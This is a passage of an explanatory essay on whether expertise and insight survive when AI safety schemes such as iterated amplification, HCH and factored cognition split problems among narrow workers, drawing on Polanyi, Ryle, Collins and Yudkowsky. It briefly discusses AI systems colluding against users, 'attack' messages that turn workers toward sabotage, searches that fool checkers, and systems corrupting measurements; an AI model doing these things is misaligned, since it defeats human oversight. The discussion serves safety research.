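# Tacit knowledge and integrated understanding when work is split among narrow workers

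## What tacit knowledge is, and why anyone would show workers only a small piece of a problem

Some proposals for using powerful AI safely divide a hard problem among many workers, human or AI, and show each worker no more than about a page of it. Suppose the problem is to choose between two designs for a city's public transport. One worker estimates the cost of a tunnel under a particular street, another forecasts how many passengers will change at a particular station, and a third compares two cost estimates without knowing what they are for. Other workers combine those answers, still a page at a time, until they reach a recommendation. A good transport planner would normally form a view by studying each design as a whole for months. The question is whether the page-at-a-time process can match that planner, and whether it can ever produce the kind of insight that people credit to long immersion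 in a problem.

Tacit knowledge is one thing that might go missing. It is knowledge or skill that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. A baker who can feel that the dough needs another minute has tacit knowledge. The recipe is explicit knowledge, because it is written down and a stranger can use it. Formulas, diagrams and computer code are also explicit. Codification means turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge, and it takes effort, since the baker would first have to work out what she is feeling for.

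Integrated understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a problem depend on one another, might also be lost. It lets someone see how changing one part affects the rest. Anyone who has planned a wedding has had some of it. Moving the date changes which venues are free, the venue limits the guest list, and the guest list determines the catering bill. Even if all these facts were written down, the plan would still go wrong if a different person held each one.

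A bounded worker is a person or AI system that works on one small task for a short time and sees only what others pass to it, like a temp hired for a morning to check one column of figures. A narrow interface is a short, explicit message containing everything one bounded worker receives from another. For example, a cook who sees only the waiter's slip learns that table six wants two soups without cream, but not why.

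### How the schemes divide a task

The best-known scheme is iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a human expert, H, and an AI agent, X. When H receives a question, H asks X a series of smaller questions that would help, one at a time, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of them. X then learns to predict, from the original question alone, the answer that H and X reached together. X's answers are random at first, so H can answer only easy questions, without help. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns the harder answers, and the process repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate H's part of the job, and that model working with X supplies most of the training data.

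One of the paper's toy problems splits cleanly. It gives a fixed rule for shuffling 64 cards and asks where card x ends up after 40 shuffles. If σ is one shuffle, then σ⁴⁰(x) = σ²⁰(σ²⁰(x)), so H asks where x lands after 20 shuffles, gets the answer y, and asks where y lands after 20 more. Whoever answers the second question doesn't need to know about x. Transport planning splits less cleanly. Christiano and colleagues sketch a split into usefulness, cost and risks, then into smaller questions such as the interest rate on the city's debt. They argue that the split need not be efficient. The answers to the small questions only have to help somewhat, because even a small improvement gives X something better than itself to learn from.

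The finished agent does not have to work in pieces. Training discards the tree of sub-questions, and Christiano and colleagues expect that the agent may learn to treat a problem as a whole. But the process that generates its training examples is still split into narrow pieces, and insight might fail to appear there.

HCH is the idealised end point of this loop. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. If M imitated Amp(M) perfectly, consulting M would be equivalent to consulting a human who can consult another such human, and so on. This is why Christiano's name for the result, "Humans Consulting HCH", contains itself. If each person consults three others, a tree with ten layers below the top holds 88,573 people. Nobody will build HCH, since that would take infinite data, an infinitely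 large model and infinite training time, but it is useful as a test case. Hubinger notes that if hard problems need "intuitive flashes of insight" that trees of people cannot replicate, a model trained towards HCH will fall short too.

Factored cognition is the research programme on whether real thinking can be divided this way. The non-profit Ought described it in a talk, *Factored Cognition* (2018), using what it called a cognitive workspace. A person opens a workspace and finds one question. They can reply, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different person in a fresh workspace, and they divide a budget among those sub-questions. Each person has perhaps 15 minutes and sees only the question and the answers that come back. The time limit is meant to stop anyone from building up understanding that isn't in the record. Workers pass large objects along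 as pointers, which are references they don't have to open. A worker can ask why the hero of a novel crashed the car, attach a pointer to the novel, and never read it.

Ought showed that such a system can in principle run any computer program. So if the system fails at a problem, the reason will be that its short-lived workers could not come up with the right procedure, since they could have carried it out. Ought itself raised a difficult case, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader reaches that problem after solving dozens of easier ones and forming habits of thought along the way. In its talk, Ought offered only a tentative idea of what would replace those habits. It later tried relays of people working in ten-minute turns.

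### Why keep the workers narrow

A worker who sees only a small piece of a problem is badly placed to plan around the whole. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler (2025) argues that a group of AI systems would find it hard to collude against the people using them if information flowed through few channels, each system made a single decision without memory of earlier ones, and the systems shared no knowledge of the wider situation. Drexler adds that builders have everyday reasons to want most of these conditions anyway, such as stable results. The argument is informal game theory with no experiment to support it. It also fits iterated amplification badly in one respect, because Drexler lists similarity among the actors as something that makes collusion easier, and iterated amplification uses copies of one agent. Christiano and colleagues count this similarity as a benefit, because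 copies that all want to solve the problem in front of them don't maneuver against each other.

A worker is narrow here if it sees only a small piece of the problem. Drexler allows large, very capable models to fill every role, which leaves open whether a skilled enough worker could infer the rest of the problem from the piece it sees.

People can also check short inputs in advance. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries about an "attack", meaning a message that makes a cooperative worker uncooperative, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Extra copies of the same worker wouldn't help, because the same argument would work on all of them. But if workers only see simple questions, testers can search those questions for attacks beforehand. At one question every 30 seconds, ten people could write about two million a year, and with some effort to target suspicious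 cases, a search equivalent to 100 million random questions looks feasible. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions, but quite unsafe relying on this for 10³⁰.

Those numbers allow very little text. William Saunders calculates in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that 10⁸ possible inputs corresponds to about ten words of ordinary English, and 10³⁰ to about 38. Saunders calls a person restricted to inputs of this size a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as fits into a time limit of between 15 minutes and a day. A full page of text has far too many possible versions for testers to try them all, so the case for giving workers page-sized pieces has to rest on the other reasons.

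Christiano also gives a condition under which splitting makes questions simpler. Let µ(Q) be the probability that somebody inventing questions at random comes up with Q, and let the complexity of Q be −log µ(Q), so that elaborate questions score high. Suppose that half the time this person thinks of a big question and then picks one of its N sub-questions. "When did this happen?" is a sub-question of a great many big questions, so it gets probability from all of them. It is simpler than the big question it was split from if that question has at most 1/(2N) of the big questions' combined probability. With N = 16 the limit is one in 32, so the sub-question must leave out about five bits of information, and someone holding it should not be able to guess what it is for. Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity exists, but this condition still conflicts with integrated understanding,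 because it fails if a worker could reconstruct the whole from the part.

Showing workers only a small piece of a problem sacrifices skill, and Christiano openly accepts this. A good translator has absorbed thousands of sentences and their translations, and may be able to use that skill only on a whole sentence, so splitting the sentence makes the translation worse. Christiano proposes splitting it anyway and having the system learn when it can safely rely on outside help, including human experts. Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth system would not be learning to reason as people do. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

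Splitting up a problem also produces explicit steps that people can read, unlike a hunch. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts judging a system by its results with judging it by its process. Results don't help in judging a policy whose effects take thirty years to show, and a capable system judged only by results may find it easier to corrupt the measurements than to do the work. Engineers had no record of earlier launches to go on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. However, iterated amplification trains on questions and final answers. In a later note to its 2018 talk, Ought conceded that the trained agent reproduces the conclusions of the tree of workers but not their steps, so checking the agent would require separate tools that look inside it.

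The remaining reason is that people can give an AI ten thousand demonstrations of a task that takes a few minutes, but not of a decade of transport planning. Christiano and colleagues tested something like this on five toy problems. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers, while their method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and learned almost as quickly. However, a short hand-written program stood in for the human expert throughout, so the result shows that an AI can learn splitting from relatively few demonstrations when somebody already knows how to split. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the harder question of whether people can split interesting real problems.

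### What an AI worker has in front of it

An AI language model works from something close to a literal page. This is its context, the text available to it while it works, which may include instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the output of any programs it has run. Beyond that text, it has only what it learned in training. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, treats context as a scarce resource. Text is divided into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs. Recall becomes less accurate as the text grows, well before the context is full.

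Engineers have several ways round this. They can have the model summarise a nearly full context and start again from the summary, though Anthropic warns that a summary can drop details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". The model can also keep a file of notes and reread it, or hand part of the job to a subagent, a second copy with an empty context. The subagent might get through tens of thousands of tokens but report back through a narrow interface of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, a few pages at most.

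In 2026 agents also work in teams. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent puts tasks on a shared list and its teammates claim them. A teammate can claim a task only when the tasks it depends on are complete. Agents message each other by writing to mailbox files. Each has its own context, and teammates don't get the lead's conversation history. Anthropic recommends teams for work that can be split into independent parts, and a single session or subagents for work that is sequential or has many dependencies. The work is divided for speed and to give each agent room to think, not to hide the project from teammates, who can open the rest of the code.

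### Why a firm is a poor comparison

Advocates of dividing work point out that companies already do it. Drexler calls human organisations today's superhuman entities. Christiano and colleagues take the success of organisations as support for their main assumption, and add that copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than staff, partly because the copies can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel.

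But in an ordinary firm everyone knows what the project is. An engineer who draws a bracket knows that it holds up part of a wing, can ask the person who designed the wing, and will probably still be there next year, remembering why the last bracket cracked. The strict schemes deliberately remove all of this. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes an arrangement much closer to the firm's, in which the company's staff and AI agents work in the same discussion threads so that anyone can pick up where someone else left off. The record of companies is good evidence that divided labour works among people who share a great deal of background, but much weaker evidence that it works among workers who share only a page of context.

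There are four positions on whether deep insight could survive the strict version. The first is that some knowledge cannot be put into words, so a narrow interface will always lose it. The second is that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem at once. The third, more hopeful, is that notes, charts, code and other representations that many workers read and change can serve as a single mind's memory would. The fourth is that the skill can stay unwritten if every narrow worker is trained in it, because then it never has to cross the interface.

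## The view that some knowledge cannot be put into words

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, gave this view its best-known form. He argued for it at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summarized it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that people know more than they can tell. His favourite example was riding a bicycle. Most cyclists ride well but cannot explain how they stay upright, and some would give a wrong explanation.

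There is a correct explanation of how a cyclist stays upright. A rider who begins to fall to the left steers left, and the curve throws the bicycle upright again. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule as r ∼ v²/a, where r is the radius of the curve, v the speed and a the angle of imbalance. Gravity tips the bicycle over in proportion to g tan a, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the curve rights it in proportion to v²/r. Setting these equal gives r = v²/(g tan a). A cyclist moving at 5 metres a second and leaning by two degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 73 metres, and at half that speed about 18 metres. Riders can't use this formula to balance, because they would have to measure the lean, calculate the radius and set the handlebars before falling, then do it all again a moment later.

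The formula may fail partly because it describes riding poorly. *The mysterious biomechanics of riding* (Cain, 2016) pointed out that researchers had equations for how a bicycle balances without a rider, but only partly understood how a human rider controls one. Yet even when a rider understands everything he needs to be told, he may still be unable to ride. Destin Sandlin, an engineer and expert cyclist, tried a bicycle with a gear on its handlebar that turned the front wheel the opposite way. The reversed steering was the only new fact he needed, and he understood it immediately, but ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* reports that he then needed eight months of daily practice. By the end he could no longer ride a normal bicycle, though that skill came back in 15 minutes. This is one man's experience, but a longer or clearer explanation would hardly have shortened his practice by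 much.

### Attending from one thing to another

In his explanation, Polanyi distinguishes two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is awareness of what a person is attending to, and subsidiary awareness is awareness of what they rely on while attending to something else. Someone feeling their way through a dark room with a stick at first notices jolts against the palm. With practice, they feel the tip of the stick touching the furniture. They still rely on the jolts, but they now attend to the furniture.

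Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that a person cannot focus on a thing and tacitly rely on it at the same time. If someone says the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers may become unable to play. If this is right, an expert who tries to write down what she relies on must focus on it, and it then stops working as it did.

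Another of Polanyi's examples is closer to the situation of a narrow worker. If you move your finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it approaches your eye, which it doesn't normally do. The paper has hidden only the surroundings, which you weren't looking at. Polanyi calls these marginal clues, because you could have looked at them directly. He distinguishes them from subliminal clues, such as the tension in your eye muscles, which you cannot observe at all. A page-sized question might likewise leave out things an expert would have used without noticing. Someone could still add the marginal clues to the page if they knew those clues mattered.

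Polanyi also drew on a psychology experiment by Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shocks but could not correctly say which syllables came before them. This shows that people can have knowledge they can't report, but not that nobody could report it, since the experimenters could have listed the syllables on a card. Polanyi mentions that some subjects in a later experiment worked out what brought on the shocks and deliberately avoided them. In other cases, the format of the test keeps people from showing what they know. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

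The bicycle example applies to transport planners' work only if thinking resembles riding, and Polanyi held that it does. He claimed that there is no break between perceiving an object and making a scientific discovery, since both combine clues that the person cannot fully list. His best support comes from trained judgement. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and a specialist in insects needs years of practice to classify new specimens. For discovery, he argues mainly by analogy and cites a nineteenth-century description of how Kepler's observations looked different once he had thought of the ellipse.

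He goes further and claims that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since somebody has to understand the words. The difficulty therefore lies with the reader. Someone who has never seen a car could learn a driving manual by heart, then sit at the wheel, find the pedals from the illustrations, and practise until they no longer think of the text. The manual helps a great deal, but they still have to practise. A worker with fifteen minutes and no memory of earlier sessions has almost no time to do that.

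### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, reached a similar conclusion by logic. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle was arguing against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out.

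1. Suppose that every skilled action requires the person to consult a rule first, and to consult it skilfully.
2. Consulting a rule is itself something people do well or badly, since they have to pick the right rule and see how it applies.
3. By step 1, doing this well requires them to consult a second rule, about how to pick and apply the first.
4. Consulting the second rule well requires a third, and so on without end.
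5. Nobody can finish an endless series of consultations, so nobody could ever begin a skilled action.
6. People do act skilfully, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle borrowed a companion argument from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds another premise, that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Adding more premises will never help, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion.

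Philosophers have attacked the regress at its first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports an objection by Carl Ginet, who observed that people leaving a room turn the doorknob without thinking. They use their knowledge that turning it opens the door, but they don't stop to consider that fact. If people can use facts automatically, step 1 misdescribes the view that skill consists in knowing facts. Defenders of Ryle have two answers. Some, including Noë (2005) in *Against Intellectualism*, think a similar regress argument works better. One candidate starts from the chess player's problem, that bringing the right maxim to mind at the right moment can be clever or stupid even when it isn't deliberate. The other answer is that Ryle was never arguing against the modern theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* reads him as denying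 that intelligence requires special inner acts of considering truths, and says later writers wrongly turned this into a claim about mental states.

Even the modest version matters for narrow workers, because it means written instructions ultimately depend on something the reader can already do. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives the example of assembly instructions, which are useless to someone who doesn't know what a screwdriver is. A second leaflet could explain screwdrivers, but its reader would need some other skill to follow it.

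The regress does not show that skill cannot be described. Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he valued maxims as teaching aids, calling them "banisters for toddlers". But he denied that a pupil could acquire the skill by collecting such statements. Pupils need exercises and someone to correct them.

### If know-how were knowledge of facts

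Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view in *Knowing How* (2001). *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak 2008) quotes their definition, on which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way w such that she knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation". In *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson add that a baseball fielder acts just as automatically on knowing when to raise his mitt as on knowing how to catch. If automatic action ruled out knowledge of facts, he wouldn't know when to raise it either.

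Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, a message won't necessarily deliver it. A swimming instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner then knows the fact but still can't swim. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, makes the same point about football, where knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way may not amount to knowing how to score. The last clause of Stanley and Williamson's definition requires that the fact be known in a practical way, so they can answer that the beginner knows it only by observation. But the instructor's sentence conveyed the fact without conveying the practical way of knowing it.

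Critics doubt that the clause explains anything. John Koethe worries that it reintroduces know-how under another name, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it cannot solve the swimming problem. Bzdak objects on different grounds, citing an amnesic patient who gained know-how without learning new facts.

Carlotta Pavese's version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the most useful here. Pavese compares a practical way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can perform, along with ways of combining them. On this view, an experienced cook can learn a new dish from a written recipe because the cook can already whisk, fold and reduce. Someone who has never held a whisk may fail with the same recipe. Ought's demonstration that its workers could in principle run any computer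 program also depends on the workers already being able to perform the basic steps. A narrow interface can convey any skill that somebody has broken into steps the reader can perform and combine. Neither Ryle nor his critics settle whether anyone can break a planner's judgement into such steps.

### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, thinks that much of the mystery about tacit knowledge comes from treating several things as one. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides it into relational, somatic and collective kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he says that relational and somatic tacit knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective tacit knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee".

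Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people leave it unsaid. They may be keeping secrets, or an expert may not realise what the other person needs to hear, as when physicists copying a laser from published papers didn't know that the length of one wire mattered. A longer message will convey the knowledge if it happens to include what the reader is missing, but the writer doesn't know what that is. Extra time helps more if the reader can use it to ask questions. A photograph of the workbench might help most, since it shows things that neither side thought to mention. A narrow interface is therefore badly suited to conveying this kind of knowledge, even though words could express it.

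Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is unspoken because of the limits of human bodies and brains. More time helps the rider, either through practice or by slowing the task down, but a longer message does not. Collins mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's and a bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple. On a small enough asteroid, a rider could perhaps work through the formula for balancing. Changing the recipient may also help, since a machine with sensors and a fast processor can use an equation that no cyclist can. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes a patient who cannot say how her rash has changed if the change depends on slight shifts in temperature and antibodies that she cannot feel. An instrument could record those shifts and might even yield an equation.

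Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. Chicago Reference classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic but riding in traffic as collective, because riding in traffic depends on what other road users expect. Collins makes a similar distinction in analysing a master baker's work. A machine can take over much of it, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who will eat it. A longer message only postpones the problem, because understanding the words in each added rule requires the same background. Henry's example is a flow chart for diagnosing rashes. It assumes that the patient thought the rash worth a visit, which varies between cultures, and that the doctor can tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. A different format would require similar assumptions. More time helps if the person spends it among people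 who already have the knowledge.

A worker who already belongs to the society doesn't need this background in the message. The same may be true of an AI model that has picked up social conventions from human writing without anyone spelling them out. Collins's distinction is therefore about what people can make explicit and doesn't limit what they can learn.

Henry has some evidence on how common each kind is. He and his colleagues filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and then interviewed them about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned things that people had failed to notice at the time, which Henry counts as relational. This gives some hope that more tacit knowledge can be written down. However, the method could only pick up what people were able to talk about after seeing themselves on film, so it was biased towards knowledge that can be put into words.

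The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. An expert who says "I just know" may have a reason she could give in one sentence, or a habit she could never describe, and she may not know which.

### The price of writing it down

Economists have been more sceptical still. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argue that much of what people call tacit is merely uncodified. Somebody could write it down, but the benefit would not justify the effort. Suppose a manual takes C hours to write, and teaching one person takes t hours face to face or m hours from the manual. Writing the manual saves time overall once the number of learners exceeds C/(t − m). If it takes 2,000 hours to write and saves 20 hours per learner, a workshop that trains three apprentices a year would need more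 than 33 years to recover the time. The workshop would probably leave its knowledge unwritten, and a visitor might mistake it for knowledge that cannot be put into words.

Cowan, David and Foray add that a written source can exist and go unnoticed. Members of a profession may have studied the same textbooks so thoroughly that nobody opens them any more. An outsider who sees them working without instructions takes their knowledge to be tacit, although it is written down in what Cowan, David and Foray call the "codebook". Their remedy would be to give the outsider the codebook. That may be a lot to fit on a page, though, and Ryle's point still applies to whoever has to read it.

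This is a strong explanation of why firms and laboratories write down so little, and it offers some hope that page-at-a-time schemes can work. If AI makes writing cheap, or if thousands of workers will reuse the same note, then knowledge that was never worth recording becomes worth recording. But the argument covers only what people could write if someone paid them. Cowan, David and Foray set aside knowledge that nobody can articulate, on the grounds that it has little interest for economics. They do not refute Polanyi on the reversed bicycle, where the new fact took almost no effort to state.

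Stephen Turner raises a different objection. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he asks how the same unspoken thing could get into many different heads. Learners can't copy a hidden habit directly, because they see only what other people do and are corrected when they do it wrong. Two people with different histories could come to behave alike while relying on different habits, just as two pupils can reach the right answer by different methods. Turner concludes that there are individual habits, but no good reason to believe in a shared tacit object behind them.

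This counts against Collins's picture of knowledge that society holds and individuals tap into. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins compares the links between people's brains to the links between neurons in one brain. Collins also likens the social to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which plainly had effects. The dispute makes little difference to newcomers, who need years of exposure and correction whether Collins or Turner is right. It matters more for people who rely on short messages. If Turner is right, two experts who have agreed on every familiar case may, without warning, read the same sentence differently in an unfamiliar one. Exact copies of one AI model are a partial exception, because they start with the same habits.

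### Unsaid, too costly to say, or unsayable

A message can fail to pass on a skill for three reasons, each with a different remedy. The sender may have left something out because they didn't know the reader lacked it, in which case letting the reader ask questions should fix the problem. The knowledge may take too much time or money to explain, and then readers should do better as the writers get more of both. Or it may be impossible to put into words. If so, readers will keep failing however good the message becomes, and will succeed only after practice or time spent with people who have the skill.

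One failed attempt to explain something is weak evidence that it can't be put into words, since a better explanation might exist. Riding a bicycle is a more persuasive example because people have correctly stated the rule for balancing, and it still doesn't help learners. Even so, this shows only that the rule doesn't help a person, and a machine might be able to follow it. Comparing a one-page note with a full apprenticeship won't show whether the knowledge can be put into words, because the apprentice gets answers to questions, extra hours of explanation and practice all at once.

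## The view that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem

Even if a transport planner could write down everything she knows, dividing the problem among several people might still prevent a breakthrough. On this view, a breakthrough comes when somebody notices that a fact from one part of a problem changes another part, and nobody can notice that unless they have both parts in mind.

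Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, pressed this objection against iterated amplification in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano had asked him to name something such a system could never do. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart worker that each run for at most one day. A copy knows only arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of these copies would invent Hessian-free optimisation.

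A computer trains a neural network by adjusting its n internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its error f. It can take better steps by using information about how the slope of f changes in every direction, but the table of those changes, called the Hessian, has n² entries, or a trillion for a million weights. Hessian-free optimisation computes only the Hessian's effect along a chosen direction v, without writing out the table. It does this by comparing the slope at the current weights w with the slope a tiny step ε away along v: Hv ≈ (∇f(w + εv) − ∇f(w))/ε.

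Yudkowsky knew the method was already out of fashion, but he chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any picture would explain this method well enough for an engineer to use it, or that someone who didn't know calculus would think of such a picture. He set the one-day limit because he understood Christiano's plan to need many short demonstrations.

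### Good workers running a procedure they do not understand

Yudkowsky's challenge is that either some worker comes to understand the method, which seems impossible for someone who has only just reached algebra, or the workers follow a procedure that produces the method without any of them understanding it. In the second case, their good intentions no longer control the result, because they can't refuse to help with a harmful use of Hessian-free optimisation if they don't know what it is.

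Yudkowsky borrowed an image from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese, but Yudkowsky added that the person inside couldn't use it to order the food they like. Christiano had once described to him a system of people who live for one day and pass messages around by phone number, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but not unfair.

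Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole, but said he had never assumed otherwise in his argument. He thought a system becomes harmful because of particular optimisation pressures, meaning that something inside it is searching for results nobody wanted. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. If that works, the whole can be safe without the workers understanding it. He conceded that "we're back to square one" if well-meaning workers end up running a harmful search anyway.

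Christiano thought the other half of the dilemma, whether such workers could invent anything difficult, depended on how far people can divide thinking. He wanted to settle it by experiment. Machine learning in 2018 was far from inventing new algorithms, so he proposed simpler tests on tasks that seemed to him even harder to divide than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He first needed to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder to divide. In the comments, Christiano said there was a good chance that people could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces, and he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. When somebody reminded him two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier questions, but much slower progress than he had hoped.

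### A week or ten minutes

Much of the disagreement in the comments was about how long each worker lives. Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist working for a year. Together, the 100,000 would do more than 1,900 years of work. The sceptic thought they probably could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined time would be over 40,000 forty-hour weeks.

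The worry was that workers would spend too much of their time catching up. Suppose each worker has L hours and needs d of them to absorb what earlier workers found. That leaves L − d hours for new work, so a job that would take one person T hours needs at least T/(L − d) workers in a row. If each worker has a forty-hour week and spends eight hours catching up, a 2,000-hour job needs 63 workers. If catching up takes the whole turn, no number of workers will finish. The sceptic guessed that a scientist with a week would lose only a day or two. Another commenter imagined research problems on which each scientist would spend the entire week absorbing earlier work and then vanish. If there is more to absorb as the work goes on, the formula also understates the disadvantage of short turns.

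Christiano answered that nobody has to absorb everything. If a theory is that reality satisfies two constraints, A and B, one worker could be responsible for A and another for B. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, because intuition is only a faster way to reach what formal steps would also reach. This is a good answer for calculus once somebody has invented it, but it is less convincing for the earlier stage, when nobody knows which constraints to look for.

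### Ramanujan and the street of houses

A story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan shows how puzzling that earlier stage can be. A friend asked him to solve a problem about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the problem for every possible length of street. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

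Checking the answer is easy. If n is 288 and x is 204, the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. It is also possible to give a route to it in explicit steps:

1. The condition on the two sums simplifies to n(n + 1)/2 = x².
2. Setting m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x turns this into m² − 2y² = 1, so m/y must be very close to √2.
3. The continued fraction for √2 is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and cutting it off at deeper and deeper levels gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on.
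4. Every second fraction in that list, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. The fraction 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with x = 6, and 577/408 gives the street of 288.

Each step is easy to follow, but the first two don't suggest continued fractions. Alex Zhu makes a similar point in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, so explicit reasoning can verify them. Zhu sees no reason to think it could have generated them, and knows of no mathematician since who has reasoned as Ramanujan did. This threatens the safety of Christiano's scheme as well as its capability. The people in the tree are supposed to know, together, at least as much as the AI they oversee, and an AI with intuitions like Ramanujan's might know things they could not work out.

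Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, replied that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the AI by finding out how its intuition works and then reasoning in the same way. Dai found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. Christiano assumes that if the AI takes N steps, the tree can keep up using some fixed multiple of N steps. But understanding an opaque procedure may require a new theory of why it works, and the number of steps needed could grow much faster than N. If it grew as N², keeping up with a million steps would take a trillion. Another commenter suggested that the tree could reject anything it failed to understand within its budget. That would be safer, but the tree might then reject sound insights like Ramanujan's.

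A cruder way to get ideas is to propose enormous numbers of guesses and keep the ones that pass a check, without understanding where they come from. Christiano suggested this as a substitute for creative insight, but warned that a powerful search may also find a proposal that fools the checkers. Mathematics is the safest place to try it because a computer can check a proof line by line, as computers now do for many proofs written by AI.

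The Ramanujan story is weaker evidence for long immersion than it looks. He knew within a minute of hearing the puzzle what kind of answer it had, so a fifteen-minute limit would not have stopped him. Rafael Harth's essay *Intuition* argues that the brain hides most of the steps in all thinking, so intuition is not a special way of thinking. People use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards. Everyone has a stock of "primitives", mental operations that feel like a single step. Most people have one for judging where a ball will land. Harth's account suggests that the years Ramanujan had already spent on mathematics gave him one that took him from a puzzle to a continued fraction.

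Short-lived workers can use the primitives they arrive with, but Harth doubts that they can build many new ones, since that usually takes long experience. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, though he thinks it is probably not literally true. That would be 40,000 fifteen-minute turns, with no worker remembering the earlier ones. A tree staffed by experts would therefore start with impressive abilities but hardly improve, while one person who thought for long enough could keep improving. This applies more to HCH than to iterated amplification, where the AI gains experience from one round to the next.

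### Knowledge that waits for its cue

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, raised another difficulty in a discussion with Harth. A programmer can get by with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, even though it isn't quite true. She remembers that file paths are an exception when she writes one, and that a system library may be another when she calls it. She doesn't need to list the exceptions beforehand.

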